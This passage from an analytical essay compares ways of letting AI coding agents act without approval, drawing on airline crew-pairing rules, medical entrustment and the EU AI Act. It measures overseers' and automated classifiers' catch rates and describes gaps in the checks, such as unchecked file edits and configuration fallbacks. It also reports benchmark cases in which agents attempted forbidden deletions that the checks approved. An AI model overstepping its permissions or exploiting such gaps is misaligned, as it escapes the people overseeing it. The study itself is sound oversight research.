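The next table compares the arrangements, using the same assumptions about familiarity and blind spots as before and assuming that the two reviewers miss errors independently outside the blind spot.

| Arrangement | Errors caught if 10% are date errors | Errors caught if 50% are date errors |
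|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer reviews everything | 63% | 35% |
| Random reviewer for each change | 59% | 54% |
| Senior engineer, plus a second review of 10% of changes | 65% | 39% |
| Senior engineer, plus a second review of 50% of changes | 74% | 55% |

With a small sample, the second review mainly alerts the company that errors are getting through. If 10% of changes are reviewed twice, a date error still gets through 94% of the time, and the agent must make about 50 such errors, instead of five, for the chance of catching at least one to reach 95%. The company should review a much larger share of changes twice when they could do serious harm before anyone reversed them.

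The sample size depends on what the company wants to learn. Suppose 5% of the agent's changes are wrong and half of the errors are date errors. A second review of about 200 changes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one date error. It takes many more changes to show that the senior engineer catches fewer errors than the other reviewers. For this calculation, we ignore familiarity and assume that everyone catches 60% of errors outside the senior engineer's blind spot. The table shows roughly how many changes two people must review for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level.

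| Share of errors in the blind spot | Senior engineer's catch rate | Second reviewers' catch rate | Changes needed if 5% are wrong | Changes needed if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 20% | 60% | 500 | 1,300 |
| Half | 30% | 60% | 900 | 2,300 |
| One-third | 40% | 60% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| One-sixth | 50% | 60% | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The test compares the errors each reviewer alone caught. If familiarity raises the senior engineer's catch rate on other errors to 70%, that hides part of the gap, and the number of changes in the second row rises from 900 to about 1,300.

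This comparison depends on the third person's judgement. Among 900 changes, second reviewers would catch about 19 errors that the senior engineer missed. If they also reject 5% of correct changes, they would raise about 43 false alarms. A company that counted every disagreement as the senior engineer's mistake would blame that engineer for about 62 errors instead of 19.

If each second review takes five minutes, 900 of them take 75 hours, but the wait may be a bigger problem than the workload. If the agent makes 200 changes a week and the company samples 10% of them, reaching 900 reviews takes 45 weeks, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model several times. Reaching 200 reviews takes ten weeks, or two if the company samples half of the changes.

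Once a second reviewer finds a date error, the company can shorten the wait by planting 20 more in the senior engineer's ordinary reviews over the next few weeks. If the engineer misses all 20, they almost certainly catch fewer than 15% of date errors, and the company can have somebody else review any change that involves dates.

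## Aviation, medical and AI rules that depend on who supervises

A company writing rules about who may oversee its AI agent can look to existing ones. Airlines and hospitals have long had to decide when a less experienced person may act and who must supervise, and the European Union has passed a law about people who oversee AI. These rules differ most in what happens when one supervisor replaces another.

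### The Denver crash

On 15 November 1987, a Continental Airlines DC-9 crashed while taking off from Denver in a snowstorm, killing 28 of the 82 people on board. The first officer, who was flying, had 36 hours of jet experience, all in the DC-9, according to the NTSB's *Crash after takeoff due to icing, Continental Airlines, Inc., Flight 1713* (1987). The captain had worked for Continental since 1969 but had only 33 hours as a DC-9 captain, after 133 as a DC-9 first officer.

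The plane had last been deiced about 27 minutes earlier. Continental required another inspection after 20 minutes in such weather, but the captain didn't order one. The first officer then raised the nose about twice as fast as recommended, and the wing, roughened by a thin layer of ice, began to stall.

Both pilots had passed their tests, but in a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, the NTSB (1988) called their pairing a factor in the accident. The captain was "not seasoned" in supervising first officers, and a more experienced DC-9 captain might have noticed the nose rising too fast and blocked the controls. There was very little time to do so, with less than nine seconds between the captain's call to raise the nose and the first sign of engine trouble on the cockpit recording.

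One rule already took the captain's inexperience into account by requiring better visibility for landings by captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of an aircraft type. A flight attendant who knew the first officer was new had also asked who would land when they returned to Denver that day, and the captain promised to do it. But no rule covered the takeoff, which the captain gave to the first officer.

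### The crew pairing rule

A second crash added to the pressure for a new rule. In 1989, a Boeing 737 ran off the end of a wet runway at New York's LaGuardia airport and two passengers died. Pope (1991) recounts in *When A Rejected Takeoff Goes Bad* that the first officer was making their first unsupervised takeoff in a 737, and that the two pilots had never flown together before that trip. The captain later testified to saying "You've got the steering" when the plane drifted left, but the first officer thought the captain had said "I've got the steering" and eased off the rudder pedal.

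The FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995) introduced the present rule, section 121.438 of the federal aviation regulations. It has two parts:

1. At least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours of airline flying on the aircraft type, in either seat. If the captain has h₁ hours and the first officer has h₂, the crew may fly if max(h₁, h₂) ≥ 75.
2. If the first officer has fewer than 100 hours in that role on the type, the captain must make every takeoff and landing at certain difficult airports and in poor conditions. These include visibility of three-quarters of a mile or less, a crosswind above 15 knots, and snow or water on the runway that could affect the plane's performance. The restriction doesn't apply if the captain is a check pilot, someone qualified to supervise and assess other pilots.

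The next table applies the rule to the two crews whose crashes led to it.

| | Denver, 1987 | LaGuardia, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's hours on the type | 166, of which 33 as captain | About 2,625, of which about 140 as captain |
| First officer's hours on the type | 36 | 8 |
| Would the crew pass the 75-hour test? | Yes | Yes |
| Could the first officer make that takeoff? | No | Probably not, because the runway was wet |

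The 75-hour test would not have ruled out either crew. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted to require 100 hours in the pilot's current seat, which would have ruled out the Denver crew but not the LaGuardia crew. The FAA chose total hours on the aircraft type because it considered experience with the aircraft more important than experience in a particular seat. That choice does little about inexperience at supervising, the weakness the NTSB identified in Denver.

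The second part of the rule would have made more difference, because it bars the new pilot from the riskiest actions, so safety doesn't depend on the captain correcting a mistake within nine seconds. Making an agent wait for a qualified reviewer before it merges billing code works the same way.

The check pilot exception is the closest precedent for making an AI agent's autonomy depend on a qualified overseer. A first officer with 60 hours may take off from a snowy runway beside a check pilot but not beside an ordinary captain, even though the first officer's skill is the same in both cases.

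### Permission calculated from separate records

The airline can work all this out from each pilot's own record, because the rule gives no credit for time spent flying together. Two pilots who have never met may fly together if they have enough hours. The rule therefore doesn't address the risk of a crew's first day together, which the NTSB had pointed out in its 1994 accident study, a year before the rule.

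In return, the rule is easy to administer. The FAA estimated that a major airline had about 620 pilots for each type of aircraft. If half were captains, they could form about 96,000 different crews, but the airline only had to track 620 pilots' hours. The FAA expected 76 airlines to each spend about $1,300, for a week of a programmer's time, on new scheduling software for the pairing test. Northwest Airlines objected that its costs would reach millions of dollars, because it had to pay pilots who lost a flight to a colleague in training. The FAA replied that better scheduling could avoid this.

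Airlines also objected to the content of the rule. Alaska Airlines pointed out that a first officer sometimes has more hours on that type of aircraft than the captain, in which case making the captain take off could be less safe. It also complained that new first officers would get no practice on difficult runways. The FAA answered that the captain is always in charge, and that first officers can get this practice after their first 100 hours. A company could face the first of these problems if it had a manager oversee code that a junior engineer knew better.

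Even supporters of the 75-hour minimum conceded that the number might be arbitrary. Hours also don't measure how well somebody does a job. The first officer in Denver had lost an earlier job after failing a flight test three times, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), and Continental's background check had missed it. Frequent AI use didn't predict better reviewing in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues either. A company could therefore keep the pairing rule but replace the hours with the share of deliberately planted errors that each reviewer catches.

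The FAA also dealt with two problems that a company would face. One is that new skills fade without practice. The first officer in Denver hadn't flown for 24 days, and the one at LaGuardia hadn't made a takeoff for 39 days. Newly qualified pilots now have to fly 100 hours on that type of aircraft within 120 days. An airline can extend the deadline to 150 days if the pilot takes refresher training or satisfies a check pilot on a supervised flight. Similarly, an engineer who passes the billing test in January and doesn't review any billing code until June should retake it.

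Nobody has experience with a new aircraft type, so the FAA can grant exceptions to the 75-hour test when an airline adds one to its fleet. The FAA expected manufacturers' pilots to help during the introduction. A company that adopts a new agent could likewise ask the vendor for an experienced overseer for the first few weeks.

Pilots don't need new hours for each variation of the same aircraft type, and the LaGuardia captain's 2,625 hours came from several models of the 737. A company applying this approach to agents would have to decide which updates count as variations and which create a new type. It could base the decision on how many of the updated agent's errors are new.

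### Daily and formal entrustment in medicine

In medical training, *entrustment* is the decision to let a trainee carry out an activity with a given amount of supervision, or none. Supervisors make some of these decisions informally every day. A doctor might leave a student alone to question a 29-year-old with a cough, but stay in the room if the patient were a 49-year-old who also had chest pain. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) uses these two patients to illustrate how quickly the decision can change, and brings together earlier research that found five groups of factors behind it. The right-hand column suggests what each could mean for an agent.

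| Factor | In a hospital | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Ability, integrity, concern for others | Error rate for this class of action |
| Supervisor | General willingness to trust, past experience with trainees | Catch rate, leaning towards approval |
| Relationship | How long and how closely the two have worked together | The pair's record since the last model update |
| Task | Complexity, urgency | Complexity, harm from an error, ease of reversal |
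| Setting | Time of day, available help | Whether anyone is awake to stop the agent |

Holzhausen and colleagues describe how the relationship between supervisor and trainee changes the basis of the decision, though they don't estimate how much each factor matters. A supervisor who has never met the trainee has only what they call presumptive trust, which is based on credentials. A first impression produces initial trust, and long contact produces grounded trust. When a trainee changes supervisors, the new one has no grounded trust and starts again from the credentials.

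They also distinguish a supervisor's trust in a trainee from what the supervisor does. A supervisor may leave an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is available. Similarly, a company that counts how often engineers leave an agent unattended could overestimate how much they trust it, because sometimes nobody may have been free to watch.

The other kind of entrustment is formal. Several supervisors, often as a committee, decide that a trainee may perform an activity without supervision, and the hospital records the decision. Dutch trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology have worked under such a system since 2005, with formal decisions on 74 activities, such as performing a caesarean section. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) reports a survey of 54 directors of these training programmes and interviews with 12 supervisors.

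Nearly all the directors liked the system, but 59% didn't think that having permission for every listed activity made a trainee a competent gynaecologist. When asked for the three most important factors in letting a trainee work alone, 81% chose colleagues' experience with the trainee, 59% chose the number of workplace assessments, and 56% chose their own experience with the trainee.

In the interviews, one supervisor described a formal decision as settled: "We do not reconsider that decision in every night shift." Others preferred informal decisions because they could reverse them. One said that colleagues sometimes distrusted a trainee whose paperwork was in order, and another often saw trainees working alone before anybody had checked their records. The same trainee, with the same portfolio, could therefore have more independence with one supervisor than with another. Twelve interviews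 in one specialty can't show how often this happens.

### How much depends on the supervisor

Cianciolo and Kegg (2013) call supervisors' decisions "highly idiosyncratic" in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*. They cite research in which supervisors disagreed widely about how many years of training a doctor needs before doing fairly simple tasks alone. In their hypothetical example, an emergency doctor closely supervises a trainee from orthopaedics because of bad experiences with trainees from other departments, and continues to do so even after the trainee improves.

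In the Taiwanese ratings analysed by Chen and colleagues, trainees accounted for 26.9% of the variance, supervisors for 10.8% and particular pairings of the two for 10.4%. If the rest of the variance comes from things that change from one case to the next, two ratings of the same trainee should have a correlation of about 0.48 when one supervisor gives both. The correlation should fall by nearly half, to 0.27, when two different supervisors give them.

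The same figures show why a formal decision should draw on several supervisors. If each trainee gets ten ratings from a single supervisor, about 50% of the variance in the trainees' averages reflects differences between the trainees:

26.9 / (26.9 + 10.8 + 10.4 + 51.9/10) ≈ 0.50

Here 51.9 is the share that changes from case to case, which shrinks as the number of ratings grows. If the ten ratings come from ten supervisors, the differences between supervisors and pairings shrink as well:

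26.9 / (26.9 + 73.1/10) ≈ 0.79

For the same reason, an agent's record is more useful to its next overseer if several reviewers contributed to it, because even a thousand approvals by the senior engineer reflect only one person's judgement.

Committee decisions can still depend on who is judging. *Associations Between Residency Program Size and Readiness for Unsupervised Practice in Pediatrics* (2025) examined how committees in 48 American programmes judged whether 2,285 paediatric trainees finishing their training were ready to perform 17 activities without supervision. For four of the activities, including health screening and the care of healthy newborns, small programmes were more likely than several groups of larger ones to consider a trainee ready.

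Committees in small programmes may know their trainees better or find it harder to disappoint them, and the trainees may also get more practice at those four activities. The analysis compares committees' judgements and includes no independent test of the trainees, so it can't separate these explanations. A company with several offices could check for the same problem by giving each office's reviewers the same set of agent changes.

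Supervisors can take a similar test. Cianciolo and Kegg suggest showing them short videos of trainees with different levels of ability, then asking how much supervision each trainee needs. The organisers know how competent each trainee is meant to be, so they can tell whether a supervisor is reacting to the trainee's behaviour or to an existing prejudice. This applies the idea of seeded errors to the decision to grant autonomy. An engineer could examine records from a good, a mediocre and a bad agent, with the agents' names removed, and decide which should run overnight unsupervised.

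### The EU's rules for overseers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a school place. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

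Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

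Some weaker duties already apply. The Act's general provisions, including Article 4 on AI literacy, have applied since February 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the amended article requires providers to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. This is a much lower standard than requiring them to be able to find a specific error, such as a missing refund.

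Many companies with AI agents won't have to follow Articles 14 and 26 even after the new dates, because those articles apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that filters job applications would probably be high-risk, but one that changes a company's billing code probably wouldn't.

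The Act also leaves open how competent an overseer must be. Gardhouse and colleagues describe its human oversight requirements as fairly general. Technical standards could add detail, and companies that follow the official ones can presume they comply with the corresponding rules. But according to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned quality management.

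Suppose a company uses a hiring agent whose overseer catches 75% of seeded errors. If a colleague who catches 95% takes over, the Act doesn't entitle the agent to more autonomy. If the next overseer catches only 20%, the company may be in breach of the Act's minimum standard of competence for overseers, but the Act doesn't set a lower level of autonomy for the agent to fall back to.

A provider could fill this gap through its instructions, for example by recommending that the agent reject applicants on its own only when the overseer has passed a certain test. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system based on the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a weakness, because the monitoring is only as good as those instructions. They also argue that the Act was written on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, which is often untrue of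 agents that adapt.

### When the supervisor changes

| Rule | What happens when a new supervisor takes over | Does time together count? |
|---|---|---|
| US crew pairing | The airline recalculates from both pilots' records, and the first officer may gain or lose certain takeoffs that day | No |
| Daily medical entrustment | The new supervisor decides again, perhaps knowing only the trainee's credentials | Yes |
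| Formal medical entrustment | The permission stays with the trainee, though the new supervisor may still watch more closely | Only through what earlier supervisors reported |
| EU AI Act, once Articles 14 and 26 apply | The new overseer must be competent, and the system's permissions stay the same | No |

Only daily entrustment takes into account the relationship between two particular people, and the supervisor can withdraw that permission at any moment. None of these rules gives a named pair lasting permission. A company that gave it to an AI agent and its overseer would go further than airlines or hospitals do, with less evidence about the pair than a supervising doctor gets from working with a trainee for weeks on the same ward.

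Supervisors can still use daily judgement under a formal rule. The Dutch supervisors used both but weren't sure how to combine them, and some trainees ended up working alone without formal permission. The crew pairing rule avoids this by letting the captain be stricter than the rule but not more lenient. A captain may take over any takeoff or landing when that seems prudent, but may not give an inexperienced first officer one that the rule reserves for the captain. An agent's overseer could likewise be allowed to cancel tonight's unattended run, but not to approve one that the company's rule forbids.

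## Four forms of grant compared on one team

A company can measure its agent and its overseers separately, much as airlines keep separate records for captains and first officers. It still has to decide how to turn those measurements into a permission, and it has four options:

1. *Agent-only grant.* The company measures the agent, and if the result is good enough, anyone on the team may let it act without approval.
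2. *Minimum-standard grant.* The agent has to meet one fixed standard, and whoever oversees it has to meet another.
3. *Computed grant.* The company uses the agent's score and the overseer's score to calculate how many errors would get past both. It allows unapproved work if the answer is below a limit.
4. *Pair grant.* The permission belongs to one agent and one named person, based on their record together.

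Amazon may have tried a rough version of the minimum standard. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. A rule like this would use job title as the standard, which is easier to check than skill but a weaker guide to who catches errors.

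### Three overseers and a limit of 0.5%

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its actions wrong. It acts without approval while an overseer monitors its work. The senior engineer catches and reverses 85% of errors, an experienced colleague 60%, and the newcomer 15%. An error is *lasting* if the overseer doesn't reverse it in time. With error rate p and catch rate s, lasting errors make up p(1 − s) of all actions. The company allows unapproved work only if that share is below 0.5%.

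| Overseer | Errors caught | Lasting errors if the agent errs in 2% of actions | Lasting errors if it errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 85% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Experienced colleague | 60% | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| Newcomer | 15% | 1.70% | 0.85% |
| Team average | 53% | 0.93% | 0.47% |

The overseer therefore needs a catch rate of

s > 1 − 0.5%/p

To keep uncaught errors within the limit, the overseer must catch 75% of errors when the agent errs in 2% of actions and 50% when it errs in 1%. If the agent errs in less than 0.5% of actions, it meets the limit even if the overseer catches nothing.

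Suppose the company uses the team average for the agent-only grant, and its minimum standard requires an agent error rate of 2% or less and a catch rate above 75%.

| Grant | Who may use it at 2% | Who may use it at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-only | Nobody | All three |
| Minimum-standard | Senior engineer | Senior engineer |
| Computed | Senior engineer | Senior engineer and colleague |
| Pair | Senior engineer, if the two have a record together | Whoever has a good enough record with the improved agent |

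The agent-only grant is wrong at both error rates. At 2%, the senior engineer loses the permission because of two weaker colleagues, and at 1% the newcomer gets it because of two stronger ones. At either rate, judging the agent by its worst overseer would exclude everyone, and judging it by its best would admit everyone. A single figure for the team can't work when some members are above the limit and others are below it.

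A company might reply that it cares only about the total number of lasting errors. At a 1% error rate, the team's average of 0.47% is under the limit, but that average assumes all three overseers use the agent equally. If the newcomer runs 60% of the agent's actions and the others run 20% each, the average rises above the limit, to 0.62%.

The minimum standard works well until the agent improves. It then excludes the experienced colleague, whose lasting-error rate of 0.40% is within the limit, until somebody remembers to lower the required catch rate. The computed grant adjusts automatically. If each overseer gives the improved agent 1,000 actions a week, the computed grant allows 2,000 unapproved actions, with five or six lasting errors. The agent-only grant allows 3,000, with 14 lasting errors, more than half of them from the newcomer's share.

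The pair grant does better than the computed one only if pair effects are large. Suppose the colleague catches 48% of this agent's errors, 12 percentage points less than their general score predicts. At a 1% error rate, 0.52% of actions are lasting errors, and only testing the pair would show that they are over the limit. Such a test took 200 seeded errors in the earlier example, so it makes sense mainly for pairs close to the limit.

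The computed grant also has a problem close to the limit, because it treats both scores as exact. If the senior engineer catches 34 of 40 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 93%. At 71%, lasting errors would be 0.58% of actions, which is over the limit. If they catch 68 of 80, the same rate, the interval starts at about 76%, which is just enough to meet the limit. A cautious company would use the lower end of the interval instead of the measured rate.

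For an overnight run, the company should measure what the overseer finds the next morning. If the agent emails a wrong invoice at 2 a.m., the senior engineer can't unsend it even if she spots it at 9, so the permission shouldn't cover actions that nobody can reverse once the overseer is back.

### When an automated check comes first

A good automated check could make these differences between overseers irrelevant. Suppose one stops 89% of the agent's errors before they take effect. If the agent errs on 2% of its actions, only 0.22% of actions would be errors that get past the check. The rate of uncaught errors would then be under the limit with any of the three overseers, or with none.

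The 89% comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, which also shows how little a person can add to a check. The check in the table below is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers raised this to 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in 100, so the commands the check missed were probably harder for people to spot too. A company that measures its overseers without the check may therefore overestimate how much they add to the check.

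Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so other factors could explain part of it.

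*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes how OpenAI uses a second agent to review requests by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside its *sandbox*, a restricted area on the user's computer. In an illustration from internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7, and only 3 led to a question for the user. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues agree that users differ, since they list lack of expertise among the reasons why people approve commands without understanding the consequences, but their remedy is to ask users far less often.

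The objection is largely right about approving individual commands. A company with a check this good has little reason to let the senior engineer approve shell commands but not the newcomer.

### Errors that the checks don't cover

The conclusion changes if the check looks for only some of the agent's errors. Suppose half the errors are dangerous commands, 89% of which the check stops, and the other half are mistakes in billing logic, which it doesn't look for. Then 1.11% of actions are errors that get past the check. The table assumes that each overseer catches the same share of these errors as before.

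| Overseer | Lasting errors with no check | If the check covers all errors | If it covers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| Experienced colleague | 0.80% | 0.09% | 0.44% |
| Newcomer | 1.70% | 0.19% | 0.94% |

The newcomer meets the limit only if the check covers about 80% of the agent's errors. For coding agents, the check may well cover less. According to Anthropic's description of how it built auto mode, Claude Code doesn't send edits to files inside the project to the classifier, because people can review them later through version control. An edit that leaves refunds out of the total would go through without a check.

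Checks also have trouble when the user's intentions are unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. The requests often left out a restriction. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete somebody else's, and the check approved the deletion.

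| Product | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% |

The first column is the check's catch rate and the second is its false alarm rate. None of the three checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Stronger models didn't fix this. With a stronger model, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 forbidden actions instead of 10, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage of the check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

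The missing information was the main cause. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the checks missed 8% to 26% of these actions instead of 67% to 92%. In 384 new runs with the rules included, no agent attempted a forbidden action.

The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers took the added rules from its answer key, so the rules were always complete and correct. In a company, somebody has to know that the files belong to different people and think to mention it. The senior engineer is more likely to do this than someone who joined three weeks ago. But the engineer could also make some of this knowledge part of the check by writing the rule once in a settings file that applies to everyone, and the newcomer's agent would benefit too.

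A check can misjudge the user's intentions even when they are fairly clear. On 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it is still useful.

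People also still need to judge plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, and a check for destructive commands doesn't show whether a plan solves the right problem. Reviewing the plan doesn't replace reviewing the result, though. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. An overseer's test should therefore include flawed plans as well as flawed code.

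The last exception is high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers use. Anthropic, which published the 89% figure, still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes such changes.

A company with an automated check should therefore calculate its limit from the errors that remain:

lasting errors = p(1 − k)(1 − s′)

Here k is the share of errors that the check stops, and s′ is the share of the remaining errors that the overseer catches. The company should measure s′ by planting errors that the check has already missed. It can use the agent-only grant for any class of action where p(1 − k) is below the limit. For the other classes, it needs to know who the overseer is.

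### Objections to scoring overseers

Engineers may see seeded errors as a trap and worry that a poor score will hurt their chances of promotion. The worry is reasonable, because an engineer who has to approve every step could easily look slower than one who doesn't. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in organisations that adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests, though those users may have been more productive anyway.

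The company can tell everyone that it seeds errors, keep the results out of decisions about pay and promotion, and let people retake the test. If it allows retakes, it should combine the results of all attempts. Someone who catches 60% of errors has about a 4% chance of catching at least 30 out of 40 in one attempt, and about a 16% chance of doing so at least once in five.

Another objection is that engineers will choose lenient reviewers. They gain less from this under a computed grant, because a reviewer who catches few errors can't oversee unapproved work unless the agent rarely makes them. But this works only if the company measures the agent's error rate independently, using audited samples such as randomly assigned second reviews. If the agent errs in 2% of actions and the newcomer catches 15% of those errors, the log shows corrections to only 0.3% of actions. If the company used that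 figure as the agent's error rate, everyone would be under the limit, including the newcomer.

Reviewers might also reject more of everything to raise their catch rate. The company should therefore set a maximum false alarm rate as well.

Scores are also personal information about employees, and local law may restrict what an employer can record or how long it can keep the records. For a minimum standard, the permission system needs only a pass and an expiry date, not the score itself. A computed grant needs more, but the company could sort overseers into three or four bands and let only the people who run the tests see the exact results. Colleagues will still be able to guess who failed by noticing whose agent keeps stopping for approval.

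Absence is the most common problem. If the senior engineer is the only qualified overseer and is away on one working day in ten, the agent loses the permission on those days. If a second qualified overseer is away equally often and their absences are unrelated, the agent loses it on about one day in 100. A pair grant has no such backup unless the colleague has built a separate record with the same agent.

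AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sending an approval request to a second reviewer, or falling back to a safe default, if the first reviewer doesn't respond in time. For the billing agent, the default could be to leave its changes unmerged. The company should also decide whose score counts when one person starts a run and another checks it. If the senior engineer starts the agent in the evening and the newcomer reads the log in the morning, the newcomer's catch rate determines how many errors remain.

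A formula can also make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. The overseer can blame the limit, whoever set the limit can blame the test, and whoever ran the test can blame the agent's vendor. To reduce this problem, the company can name one overseer for each run and make a specific manager responsible for the limit. AWS advises companies to log each decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. If the agent gives work to other agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping oversight coherent.

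None of these measures makes a score fair to someone who is good at the job but bad at tests. A company with three engineers who know each other's work may reasonably decide formal scoring isn't worth the trouble and have the strongest reviewer check every billing change. Scores are easier to justify in a company with hundreds of engineers, where whoever sets the limit can't know them all.

### When each grant should lapse

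| Grant | It ends when | It pauses when |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-only | The model, instructions, tools or automated check change, or an audit finds too many errors | Somebody is investigating a serious incident |
| Minimum-standard | The agent's approval ends for any of those reasons, or the overseer's test result expires | No qualified overseer is on duty |
| Computed | Either score is out of date | The result for the current overseer is over the limit |
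| Pair | The agent changes significantly, the pair's record expires, or the person leaves | The named person is away |

When a grant ends or pauses, the agent can go back to asking someone qualified for approval. After a model update, the company has to measure only the new version of the agent, except under a pair grant, where the whole record lapses.

Nobody has established how long an overseer's test result should stay valid. A company could start with six months and adjust the period based on how many overseers fail when they retake the test.

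Current products handle expiry differently. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the permission applies to future sessions in the same repository, according to Anthropic. That permission can therefore outlast the model the user was working with. Permission to edit files ends with the session. On GitHub, an approval by the company's AI reviewer, Copilot, lapses as soon as someone adds new changes to the pull request, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

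### Permission settings in current coding agents

No widely used coding agent appears to base its permissions on how many errors the reviewer catches. The settings depend on the user, the project, the organisation and the type of action.

In Claude Code, users can switch modes during a session or save their own default. Auto mode is now the built-in default for terminal sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use the settings for health data. A project can include permission rules that apply to everyone who works on it, but Anthropic doesn't let a project's settings file turn on auto mode. Rules that deny an action override rules that require Claude to ask first, which override rules that allow the action.

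Administrators can override both user and project settings. They can turn auto mode off or give different groups of developers different settings, so a company could allow auto mode only for a group of engineers who have passed its billing test. Anthropic also lets a company supply its own program that calculates the settings when Claude Code starts. This program could look up the engineer's catch rate and the agent's current error rate, then apply a computed grant. It would also need the duty schedule if a different person reviews the work in the morning.

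Codex has similar controls. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change, from requirements, which they can't. Administrators can set different requirements for different groups, including whether users may approve actions themselves or must leave approval to the automatic reviewer. If someone belongs to two groups, only the first matching rule applies, so an engineer whose test result has expired must be removed from the qualified group, not just added to another.

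A company that relies on these groups should also plan for a failed connection. If Codex can't download the requirements and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. Requirements from OpenAI's servers can take priority over those stored on the computer, so the company can store the strictest settings on every machine and use the downloaded ones to relax them for qualified engineers. If the download fails, the senior engineer has to approve more actions, and the newcomer's agent gets no extra permissions.

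GitHub comes closest to making the reviewer's identity matter. If a repository requires approvals and an engineer asks Copilot to create a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that engineer's approval towards the requirement, so somebody else has to approve it. But the newcomer's approval counts as much as the senior engineer's, and administrators can choose to let Copilot's approval count too.
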